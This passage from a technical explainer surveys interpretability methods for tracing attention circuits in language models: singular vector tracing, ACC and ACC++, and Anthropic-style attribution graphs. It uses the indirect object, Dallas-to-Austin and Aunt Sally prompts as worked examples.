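and on the source side vₖ takes the place of uₖ. The square root divides the strength of each pair equally between the two tokens. The result is an estimate. The exact change in the score would also depend on how large the other token's component is along each direction, which the formula leaves out. Franco and Crovella do correct for layer normalisation, by scaling each contribution by the same factor as the token it was added to.

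With all 64 directions included, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to the name-movers (9,9) and (10,0) at the last token, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With the noise directions discarded, the S-inhibition head (8,6) stood out for both name-movers, and (7,3) and (7,9) were also visible for (9,9). A complete trace that kept the noise directions missed most of the heads in the published circuit.

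The signals can also be meaningful in themselves. Franco and Crovella took the 12 source-side directions that head (9,9) used most often and measured how strongly each token in the prompts was present in them. These measurements cleanly separated names from all other words. The source-side signal therefore seems to mean roughly "this token is a name", so the information about which name to avoid has to come from the destination side.

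### From 256 traces to one graph

The prompts differ in length, so the combined graph identifies tokens by role, such as END or S2, rather than by position in the sentence. The width of an edge is its contribution summed over all 256 prompts. Franco and Crovella left out edges that appeared fewer than 65 times.

The comparison with the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand uses a further filtered graph, keeping only edges that appear about 170 times or more. This graph has 21 heads, 11 of which belong to the published circuit, so the precision is 0.52. A trace that starts from the name-movers could have found only 16 of the circuit's 26 heads, so the recall is 11 out of 16, or 0.69. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the algorithm was given the three name-movers at the start. Assuming that all three survived the filter, it found 8 of the other 13 heads, along with 10 heads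 that are not in the circuit.

Those ten are not necessarily mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not trace what feeds the name-movers' keys, reasoning that the indirect object comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much task-specific information. The combined graph includes these edges and shows that the features in question reach the indirect object's token very early in the network. A head that writes these features therefore lowers the precision even if its edge is real.

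The graph also contains very active heads that earlier work had not discussed. Head (2,8) attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds both the previous-token head (4,11) and the S-inhibition head (8,6). Removing the signals it sends affected the model's performance. Head (4,3) is active at the last token, which is always a preposition in these prompts, and at the token before it.

In layers 7 to 9, many crossing edges connect the S-inhibition heads (7,3), (7,9) and (8,6) and the three name-movers in a lattice, with several routes to the same destination. Wang and colleagues had inferred from the way GPT-2 compensates for missing heads that it has redundant routes, and the lattice suggests where some of them are.

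### Removing and boosting signals

By construction, each edge represents a contribution to an attention score, but it may not affect the model's answer. Franco and Crovella tested whether it does by intervening on individual edges. They took the part of the earlier head's output that lies in the signal directions and either subtracted it (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting). A local intervention changes only what the later head receives, while a global one changes the earlier head's output and can therefore affect every component downstream.

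Almost all of the tested edges behaved as expected. Ablating an edge lowered the logit difference between the two names, boosting it raised the difference, and wider edges generally had larger effects. The interventions were very small. A local intervention typically changed the length of a token's vector by less than 1%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999.

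The control interventions used the same number of directions, chosen at random from those the later head was not using, but did not match the size of the change. Tokens have large components along the signal directions, so removing those directions will tend to remove more than removing random ones. A control that also matched the size of the change would show more clearly that the direction itself matters.

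The main exception was the name-mover (9,6). Locally ablating its incoming edges reduced its attention, as expected, but improved the model's performance, while boosting them made performance worse. Global ablation had the normal effect, which suggests that other heads use the same signals. Franco and Crovella conclude that (9,6) may play a different role from the other name-movers. *Beyond Components* (2025) offers some support, having found separate directions inside (9,6) with functions as varied as marking important entities and starting a sequence. An edge that increases a head's attention can still hurt the model's performance, and the edge's width does not show whether it does.

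They also removed several edges at once. Heads (0,9) and (0,11) lie on parallel routes, and globally ablating the outgoing signals of both heads did more damage than ablating those of either head alone. In many other cases the effects of parallel edges also roughly added up, while the effects of edges along the same route often did not. This would be expected if the second edge on a route carries information supplied by the first.

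### What the sum hides

The combined graph would look the same whether GPT-2 used every route on every prompt or used one route on half of the prompts and another on the rest. The lattice could therefore be a network of alternatives that are all available at once, or several simpler graphs laid on top of each other.

The tests on parallel edges don't show whether two routes both contribute on every prompt or each contribute on different prompts. If half of the prompts depend on route A and the other half on route B, removing both routes lowers the average logit difference by the sum of their separate effects. The result would be the same if both routes contributed independently on every prompt. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the effects prompt by prompt.

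Variengien, one of the researchers who traced the circuit by hand, pointed out that their results were also averages. Different templates could have different circuits, although Variengien expected these to be variations on the published one.

The thresholds also affect which differences between prompts appear in the graph. If the prompts are spread evenly over the 15 templates, each template accounts for about 17 prompts. Assuming an edge counts at most once per prompt, a route used on only three templates would appear about 51 times and be left out of the graph. If the two name orders are equally common, a route used for only one of them would appear up to 128 times. It would be in the main graph, without being marked as specific to one order, but not in the higher-threshold version that Franco and Crovella compared with the published circuit.

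Franco and colleagues later traced a separate graph for each prompt and found that GPT-2's graphs fell into two groups by name order, ABBA and BABA. Head (9,9) received different signals in each group (a later section covers these clusters). Summing can hide such a difference even when the same two heads communicate in both groups, because it adds contributions along different directions into a single edge width.

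Other limits come from the tracing itself and would remain with a single prompt. The graph leaves out MLP blocks, though GPT-2 needs the ones after the first layer to do the task. The 70% rule applies to the total contribution of the earlier heads, so a token can appear fully explained even if an MLP block or the token's own embedding supplied most of the signal. The algorithm also draws no edges for values. The two-direction channel that Merullo and colleagues found from (3,0) to the S-inhibition heads runs through values, so singular vector tracing can detect a link from (3,0) to those heads only if (3,0) also affects where they attend.

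The choice of starting heads also matters. Franco and Crovella took the name-movers from the earlier study, but a researcher working on a new task would first need another way to find the heads that produce the answer. Heads that spread their attention over several tokens never pass the 50% test. The algorithm also follows only positive contributions, although Franco and Crovella observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not fire.

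They think their noise rule is probably too permissive. It keeps terms based on whether the others cancel, without checking that the head would stop attending if the kept terms were removed. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) uses that check as the basis of a new method, described in the next section.

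## A separate graph for each prompt: attention-causal communication

Singular vector tracing explains an attention score, but a head's attention to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the others. A component that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the head's attention. In their 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella therefore take a counterfactual approach. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their poster on the same work, describes the goal as finding the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace (a set of directions) such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions. Franco and Crovella call this attention-causal communication, or ACC.

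Attention-causal communication gives a separate result for each combination of head, destination token and source token in a prompt. Chaining these results backwards from the output gives a graph for that prompt alone. Building the graph takes a single run of the model and no altered prompts. Differences between prompts stay visible because the graphs are not summed.

The search is hard because there are infinitely many subspaces to try. Softmax also mixes the scores, so an attention weight doesn't split into a sum of contributions. The singular directions of the QK matrix narrow the choice to 64 directions on each side in GPT-2. Franco and Crovella replace softmax with a simpler function.

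### Relative attention

If we number the tokens from one, the destination token *d* has *d* source tokens to choose from, including itself. Relative attention is the score of the chosen source token minus the average score of the other *d* − 1:

relative attention(d, s) = score(d, s) − average of score(d, j) over all j ≠ s

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into terms for directions and components. It is also positive for any token that receives more than an equal share, 1/*d*, of the head's attention. A token's weight can exceed 1/*d* only if the exponential of its score exceeds the average exponential across all the tokens. That average is never smaller than the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must be above average. Once relative attention has fallen to zero, the weight is therefore at most 1/*d*, which is the sense in which the head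 "would not have attended".

Franco and Crovella take the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the full relative attention. They then divide the amount along those directions among the upstream components and keep the smallest set of components that reaches the total. The arithmetic is close to that of their earlier noise rule, since the terms they leave out add up to zero or less. But those terms can now be interpreted in terms of attention, because together they can't give the token more than an equal share.

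The guarantee holds in only one direction, however. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 3 and −4 before the softmax. The first token's relative attention is positive, at 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, yet the head gives that token only 12% of its attention. A procedure that continues until relative attention reaches zero will therefore often remove more than necessary, and each unnecessary removal adds an edge to the graph.

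### Signals that keep heads idle

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to do at some token must still attend somewhere, often to an attention sink. Franco and Crovella traced this behaviour on indirect object prompts and found signals that cause the attention to the sink, which they call control signals. These signals are in the token that receives the attention (the source) in GPT-2, and in the tokens that attend to it (the destinations) in Gemma-2 2B.

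A graph of attention weights would show the same pattern in both models, with strong edges from many tokens to one. Only a graph whose edges record the causes of attention can distinguish them. Franco and Crovella also report a surprising degree of coordination across heads, which would make sense if a shared signal kept many heads idle.

### How ACC++ selects signals

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, went back to the real attention weight. Their method, ACC++, looks for a small set of signals whose removal would push the weight below a threshold. (The version presented at the ICML conference drops "Highly" from the title. It is the paper whose ABBA and BABA groups came up in the previous section.)

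For a given head, destination token and source token, the procedure on the destination side is as follows:

1. List the candidates. Each one pairs an upstream component with a singular direction, and consists of what that component wrote along that direction in the destination token.
2. Compute how much each candidate adds to the score of every source token that the head could have attended to. This gives each candidate a row of numbers, and the rows add up exactly to the head's scores.
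3. Rank the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention weight on the chosen token, using integrated gradients (explained below).
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidate and recompute the weight. Continue down the ranking until the weight falls below the threshold.

The removed candidates are the signals, and each becomes part of an edge from its component to the head. For the name-mover head (9,9) in GPT-2, the candidates come from 108 earlier heads, nine earlier MLP blocks and the input embedding. With 64 directions each, that makes 7,552 candidates for one side of one token pair. Removing candidates takes only arithmetic on recorded numbers, so the model does not have to run again.

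The full rows matter because a component can increase the attention one token gets by lowering another token's score. In the indirect object task, an S-inhibition head may lower the score of "John" without changing the score of "Mary". "Mary" then gets more attention, and the negative entry in the "John" column shows the head's contribution.

For the source side, the procedure keeps the destination token fixed. Each candidate is what a component wrote along one direction in all the competing source tokens, and the procedure removes it from all of them at once. Removing it only from the chosen token would make a component that writes the same thing everywhere look important, even though it doesn't favour any token over the others.

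### Integrated gradients and a worked example

Integrated gradients is a general method for dividing the output of a nonlinear function among its inputs. Transformers divide attention scores by a constant before the softmax (8 in GPT-2, the square root of 64), and the formula is simplest with these scaled scores. Let C(i, j) be what candidate *i* adds to the scaled score of token *j*. Let pⱼ(t) be the weight the head would give token *j* if every scaled score were multiplied by *t*. The attribution of candidate *i* for attention to token *s* is

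attribution(i) = ∫₀¹ pₛ(t) × [C(i, s) − Σⱼ C(i, j) pⱼ(t)] dt

At *t* = 0 all the scores are zero, so every token gets an equal share of attention, 1/*d*, and at *t* = 1 the head has its actual weights. The expression in square brackets is the candidate's contribution to the chosen token minus its average contribution across all the tokens, weighted by the attention each token receives at *t*. The candidates' attributions add up to the actual weight minus 1/*d*. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral in 64 steps.

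A plain gradient at *t* = 1 would be simpler, but it fails when one token already has nearly all the attention. At 99.9%, for example, a small change to any score hardly affects that token's weight, so every candidate would appear unimportant. Integrating from equal attention upwards includes the range in which changes to the scores still affect the weight.

In an example with three source tokens, three candidates contribute A = (2, 0, 0), B = (3, 3, 3) and C = (1, 1, 0) to the scaled scores. These add up to (6, 4, 3), which gives the first token a weight of 0.84.

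| Candidate | Contributions to the three tokens | Attribution for the first token | First token's weight if only this candidate is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.79 |

B makes the largest contribution to the first token's score, so a method that used only that score would rank it first. But removing B leaves the attention weight unchanged, because B raises all three scores equally. C increases the first token's score only relative to the third's, and removing it lowers the weight to 0.79. Removing A lowers the weight to 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ removes A and stops, so A is the only signal.

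Using relative attention would have kept C as well. The first token's relative attention is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, of which A supplies 2 and C supplies 0.5. Removing both leaves the head with equal scores for all three tokens. ACC therefore accounts for all of a head's preference, while ACC++ accounts for just enough of it that the head's attention would be unremarkable without that part.

The result is a small set, but not necessarily the smallest. The algorithm computes the attributions at the start and doesn't update them as it removes candidates. Two candidates further down the list might have had the same effect as three at the top. Several different sets can also work. If the threshold in the example were 0.8, removing C alone would be enough, but the algorithm would still pick A.

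### The threshold

The threshold is *k*/*d*, where *k* is between 1.5 and 2.5. ACC++ explains the attention to a token only if the token receives at least *k* times an equal share, and it continues the removals until the token receives less than that. The worked example has three tokens and a *k* of 1.5. For a destination token that can attend to 15 tokens and a *k* of 2.5, the threshold is about 17%, much lower than the 50% that singular vector tracing required. ACC++ can therefore also trace heads that divide their attention among several tokens.

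To choose the range, Franco and colleagues multiplied every attention weight by the number of tokens available and plotted the cumulative distribution. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the curve bends between 1.5 and 2.5, with most weights below the bend. They used 2.5 for the indirect object task in English and 1.5 for a version in four languages. They describe the choice as a heuristic that may not suit other settings.

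Graphs made with different values of *k* should not be compared by size, because a lower *k* lets in more token pairs and also requires more removals for each pair, both of which make the graph larger. With *k* at 2.5, the threshold for the first two tokens of a prompt is above 100%, so no attention from those tokens can enter the graph.

### Bias and rotary position encoding

So far, each score has been a product of two token vectors and the QK matrix Ω, but many models compute scores differently. GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector to every query and every key. Gemma uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Pythia does both. ACC++ moves these biases and rotations into the token vectors, so that each head still has one fixed matrix and one set of singular directions.

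For the bias, Franco and colleagues find a vector c that the query matrix would turn into exactly the query bias, and another that the key matrix would turn into the key bias. The score becomes

score(d, s) = (x(d) + c_Q)ᵀ Ω (x(s) + c_K)

These vectors come from the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes the query or key matrix. For example, if W_Q is the query matrix, b_Q the query bias and W_Q⁺ the pseudoinverse of W_Q, then c_Qᵀ = b_Qᵀ W_Q⁺. Multiplying c_Qᵀ by W_Q gives back b_Qᵀ.

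Rotation works in a similar way. Normally it makes the QK matrix depend on the distance between the two tokens, and the original ACC used position-specific matrices for this reason. ACC++ instead multiplies the destination vector by

M(d) = W_Q R(d) W_Q⁺

where R(d) is the rotation for position *d*. The product first turns the token vector into a query, then rotates it, and then turns it back into a vector of the original size. A matching product with the key matrix does the same for the source token. The scores are unchanged, and each head needs only one singular value decomposition. The method does require query and key matrices that can be undone without large numerical errors, and Franco and colleagues checked that this holds for the models they studied.

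The directions are now the same at every position, but the token vectors rotate relative to them. If a component writes the same vector at two positions, that vector can therefore fall mostly along one singular direction at the first position and another at the second. This can happen even when the resulting attention is identical, because under rotary encoding, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. In graphs that record which directions carry each signal, some differences between prompts in Pythia or Gemma could come from this rotation alone. GPT-2 has no rotary encoding, so this doesn't happen there.

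### From one head to a whole graph

ACC++ traces backward from the output, starting with the components that directly raise the logit of a chosen token, such as the correct answer. For each attention head among them, it identifies the destination-side and source-side signals behind the head's attention and draws edges from the components that wrote those signals. It repeats this for any heads among those components until no heads are left to explain. The user only has to specify the token to explain, whereas singular vector tracing required the user to specify which heads were the name-movers.

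Franco and colleagues report that tracing one prompt takes 5 to 10 seconds for GPT-2 or Pythia-160M on a 28-core CPU, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on a data-centre GPU.

One of their examples shows how much the graph depends on the token it is traced from. They gave Gemma-2 2B the sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card", followed by the start of its French translation, "Marie m'a donné un livre et une". The model predicts "carte" (card) as the next word with a probability of 99%, compared with only about 8% without the English sentence. In the graph traced from "carte", heads (18,6) and (19,1) attend from "une" back to the English word "card", and together they supply 19% of the traced contribution to the logit. Neither head is in the graph traced from "lettre" (letter), the second most likely word, in the same run of the model.

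A trace ends when it reaches an MLP block, because ACC++ does not trace what caused the block's output. In this example, four MLP blocks supply 67% of the traced contribution to "carte", so the graph goes back only one step for that share. An MLP block can also end a trace further upstream, where it writes a signal that directs a head's attention.

The edges also leave out what information a head moves. The graph shows why (19,1) attended to "card", but not how an English noun at one position came to promote a French noun at another. The attribution graphs of Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, have roughly the opposite gap. They hold attention patterns fixed to keep the interactions between features linear, so they show what passes through a head but not why it attended where it did. Researchers have traced the same prompt, about the capital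 of the state containing Dallas, with both methods, as the next section describes.

### Graph size and agreement with earlier circuits

ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than ACC. The table gives the average number of edges on the indirect object task.

| Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |

Gemma's graphs had 20 times as many edges as Pythia's under ACC, but only about one and a half times as many under ACC++. Most of the 20-fold difference therefore came from the method, not from the larger model spreading the task over far more connections.

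However, some of the reduction probably comes from a less demanding target. ACC continues until the remaining relative attention guarantees that the token's attention weight is no more than an equal share, whereas ACC++ can stop while the head still gives the token nearly *k* times that share.

The signals also have fewer dimensions. In every combination of model and task that Franco and colleagues tested, the most common kind of signal used only one singular direction. This reduction, too, is partly due to a change in how signals are defined. ACC first chooses a subspace and then measures what each component writes into all of it, whereas ACC++ picks the directions separately for each component. Still, single directions are easier to interpret and to match between two graphs.

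The graphs still include many of a model's components. On the prompts each model answered correctly, from a set of 3,000 indirect object prompts, the February 2026 version of the paper reports an average of 92 nodes per graph for GPT-2, 80 for Pythia-160M and 94 for Gemma-2 2B. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a typical graph includes more than half of them. By comparison, the circuit that Wang and colleagues drew by hand has 26 heads. ACC++ includes the components needed to direct attention on a given prompt, and many of these may be used for reading English in general rather than for this task in particular.

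Franco and colleagues tested the graphs by comparing them with the first published circuit for each task and model. The tasks were the indirect object task, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, and, for the two smaller models, the greater-than task. They also compared ACC and ACC++ with three methods based on patching, including ACDC. ACC++ achieved about the same precision and recall as ACC, so the match with published circuits did not depend on the thousands of edges that ACC++ leaves out for Gemma. However, a published circuit is an incomplete hypothesis, and matching it is weaker evidence than a direct test of faithfulness, like those in the MIB benchmark.

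They also repeated the earlier experiments that ablated or boosted single signals. Both interventions changed performance on the indirect object task more than the same interventions on random signals did. The token vectors hardly changed, with cosine similarities and length ratios close to 1.

These experiments matter because the tracing rule shows only that a head would have attended less to a token without certain signals, not that the answer would have changed. Another head might have compensated, as GPT-2's backup name-movers do, or the attention might have been harmful, as it seemed to be for the name-mover (9,6). An ACC++ graph would include both harmful and helpful signals, and the selection rule wouldn't distinguish between them.

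### Describing signals automatically

An edge in an ACC++ graph comes with a direction, and researchers can look for other texts in which the same direction is active. A destination signal p has a natural partner on the source side, which is the unit vector that gives the highest attention score when combined with it:

q = Ωᵀp / ‖Ωᵀp‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector. The pair describes both the query side and the key side of the head's match.

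Franco and colleagues searched a collection of general text for the token pairs that scored highest on each signal, then asked a language model to describe briefly what the marked tokens in the top examples had in common. One signal, sent from head (8,6) to the name-mover (9,9), came from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Its top examples include program code in which a second variable follows a first, and a medical text that mentions "IRS-1 and IRS-2". The language model described the marked tokens as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". This description fits the prompt, where Kelly is the second of two names, even though the examples are not about people.

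A second language model, Gemma 3 27B, then tested each description. It was given the 20 highest-scoring examples and 20 random ones, mixed in batches of ten, and classified whether the marked tokens in each example fitted the description. A description passed if the model classified significantly more of the top examples than of the random ones as fitting, after a correction for the number of signals tested in each layer.

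| Model | Signals examined | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% |

The model that wrote the descriptions was told to describe a signal only if it was more than 90% certain. It declined for fewer than 1% of the signals in each of the three models, so its confidence poorly predicted whether a description would pass.

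The test is fairly lenient. If the judge accepts a description on 6 of the 20 top examples and on none of the random ones, the p-value is about 0.01, which can be enough to pass even after the correction. A signal can therefore count as interpretable even if its description fits fewer than a third of its strongest examples. A vague description might also pass, because the test compares against random text rather than closely related text. A meaningful signal may still fail because it responds to something that is hard to put into a few words or that the describing model missed.

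Franco and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the signals are interpretable, which is fair for GPT-2 but generous for Gemma, the largest and most recent of the three models. They also caution that descriptions judged by a language model are suggestive, not conclusive. The percentages don't apply directly to the labels in the paper's example traces, because those labels came from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers used it to get the best descriptions they could, but it was too expensive to run on the full set of signals.

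## Graphs of learned features: the Dallas and Austin prompt

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs. The nodes of these graphs are learned features, because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs continue through the MLP blocks, where an ACC++ trace ends, but hold the attention patterns fixed. Researchers have used both methods to trace the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

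### The replacement model

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For a single token, the activations a at layer ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

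JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Swapping the MLP blocks for the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

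To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and add an error node at each layer and token to supply whatever the transcoder missed. The error nodes guarantee that the outputs match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

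With attention fixed, the features affect one another linearly. The edge from an upstream feature *s* to a downstream feature *t* has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where w adds up every route from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node. The total is 3.5, so the feature is active, and the three edges account for its whole activation. Tokens and error nodes can only send edges, and the output logits can only receive them.

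Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that each node's inputs sum to one, and call the resulting matrix A. The influence of every node on every other is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

As in attention rollout, a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. For one prompt whose answer was an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at the most lenient of four pruning thresholds and 27 at the strictest.

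### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In one example from the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

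A graph of the same prompt built with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Per-layer graphs also have longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 in cross-layer graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph of the same model reduced to features in layer 1. The per-layer graph may be more accurate here, because it also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph hid.

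Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs with interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted how ablating the first would affect the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

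### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answers "Austin". They grouped related features by hand into supernodes. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both branches lead to features that promote "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

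Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model's answers changed to other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals. For the most direct test of the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas run and activated the "California" features from the Oakland run, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

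This is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state, but it doesn't show how much of the answer depends on the shortcut. The researchers also chose this prompt because their method worked on it. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the same step in Gemma-2 2B, using tools that Anthropic released for open models. They wrote 100 prompts of this kind, half about US states and half about other countries, and found a supernode for the state or country in 97 of the graphs. Suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised that probability, even on prompts that Gemma answered wrongly. One of their examples was the Dallas prompt without the word "Fact", and its graph includes a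 "Texas" feature.

### The same prompt with ACC++

Franco and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. In their graph, attention first links "state" to "containing", and then "containing" to "Dallas". Head (16,3) brings information about "capital" to the last token, "is". MLP 17 then writes a signal at "is" that makes head (18,5) query for a geographic association, and the head attends to "Dallas". Head (18,5) moves "Austin" to "is", where MLPs 18 and 21 and head (22,0) reinforce it.

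| | Feature graph (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | ACC++ graph (Gemma-2 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features, tokens, errors, outputs | Heads, MLP blocks and embeddings at token positions |
| Meaning of an edge | One feature's contribution to another | A signal that makes a head attend |
| Attention | Taken as given | Traced to the components that caused it |
| MLP blocks | Divided into features | End of the trace |
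| "Texas" | A middle step | Not in the published description |

The graph by Patel and colleagues has a "Texas" feature in Gemma too, so the difference between these two graphs doesn't establish that Haiku goes through Texas while Gemma goes straight from Dallas to Austin. An ACC++ graph would show "Texas" only if it helped to direct a head's attention. If MLP blocks turned "Dallas" into "Texas" and then into "Austin" before head (18,5) read the result, an ACC++ graph would omit that step.

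A feature graph of Gemma could include an edge from a feature at "Dallas" to one at "is", but the edge would combine all the heads that carried the information. It would not identify head (18,5) or show that MLP 17 directed it there. Both graphs of Gemma could therefore be correct, and neither contradicts the graph of Haiku.

### Adding the causes of attention

On some prompts, fixing the attention patterns leaves the most interesting part of the computation out of the graph. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

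Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by writing both token vectors in an attention score as sums of features. If fᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, the score becomes

score(d, s) = sum over i and j of aᵢ(d) × aⱼ(s) × (fᵢᵀ Ω fⱼ) + bias and error terms

Each term pairs a feature at the destination with a feature at the source. The decomposition resembles the one into singular directions, but its directions come from a trained dictionary instead of the head's own matrix, so they already have descriptions. The singular decomposition has 64 terms, whereas this one has a term for every combination of destination and source features, so the number of terms grows quickly.

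The graph also has to show which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn features of the residual stream, and trained one for every layer. Edges now connect only neighbouring layers, so each edge can be divided among the heads of a single layer. However, effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear.

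For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that retrieve "Sally" seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". This is the two-step induction mechanism from the "Mr Dursley" example, except that the earlier step matches a name with a title rather than relying only on adjacent positions. Kamath and colleagues did not study what position contributes.

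When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the source side of the relevant heads, Haiku produced generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that the other heads otherwise compensate.

Like singular vector tracing, the method explains scores but not the competition between them. It lists the feature pairs for every source token, but researchers have to find the important inhibitory pairs by hand. ACC++ accounts for the competition automatically.

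A group called OpenMOSS has since replaced the attention layers with learned features as well. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a graph for the Dallas prompt with attention features as nodes, and describes a tool that builds such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Combining and comparing feature graphs

Features are harder to match across prompts than attention heads, even within one model. Head (9,9) in GPT-2 is the same head on every prompt, but when Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specific features, so comparing graphs by feature number could show little overlap between graphs of the same computation.

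The graph also changes with the dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines a prompt on which Gemma 3 4B correctly translates the Russian word for "red". The relevant features in the pruned graph were near-copies of three individual neurons with one set of transcoders, while another set gave several features whose strongest examples contained only the token "red". Two models have separate dictionaries, so their feature numbers are unrelated.

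Within a single dictionary, graphs can be averaged over many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues start with V, the fixed weight from feature *i* to feature *j* through the residual stream, and multiply it by a measure of how often the two are active together:

average weight = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

E is the average over a large collection of text. The adjustment removes many connections between features that never occur together. But it leaves out everything that passes through attention. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

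*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, lists merging graphs from several prompts as an open problem. A single graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. The review also warns that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other work had found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, while attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables for combinations of digits. These could look like two different strategies, but they may describe the same computation.

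Grouping features by meaning avoids some of these problems, since a "Texas" group can exist in any model. Grouping them by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five text examples and then sort the descriptions into groups, for about 5 cents per small graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) instead groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

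Patel and colleagues tested whether another language model could match the group descriptions to their features and to text that activates them. Their groups scored at least as well as human ones. But on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism, and most named only digits or symbols. The addition groups also scored well on the matching tests, so a high score shows that a group is coherent but doesn't show that it explains the computation.

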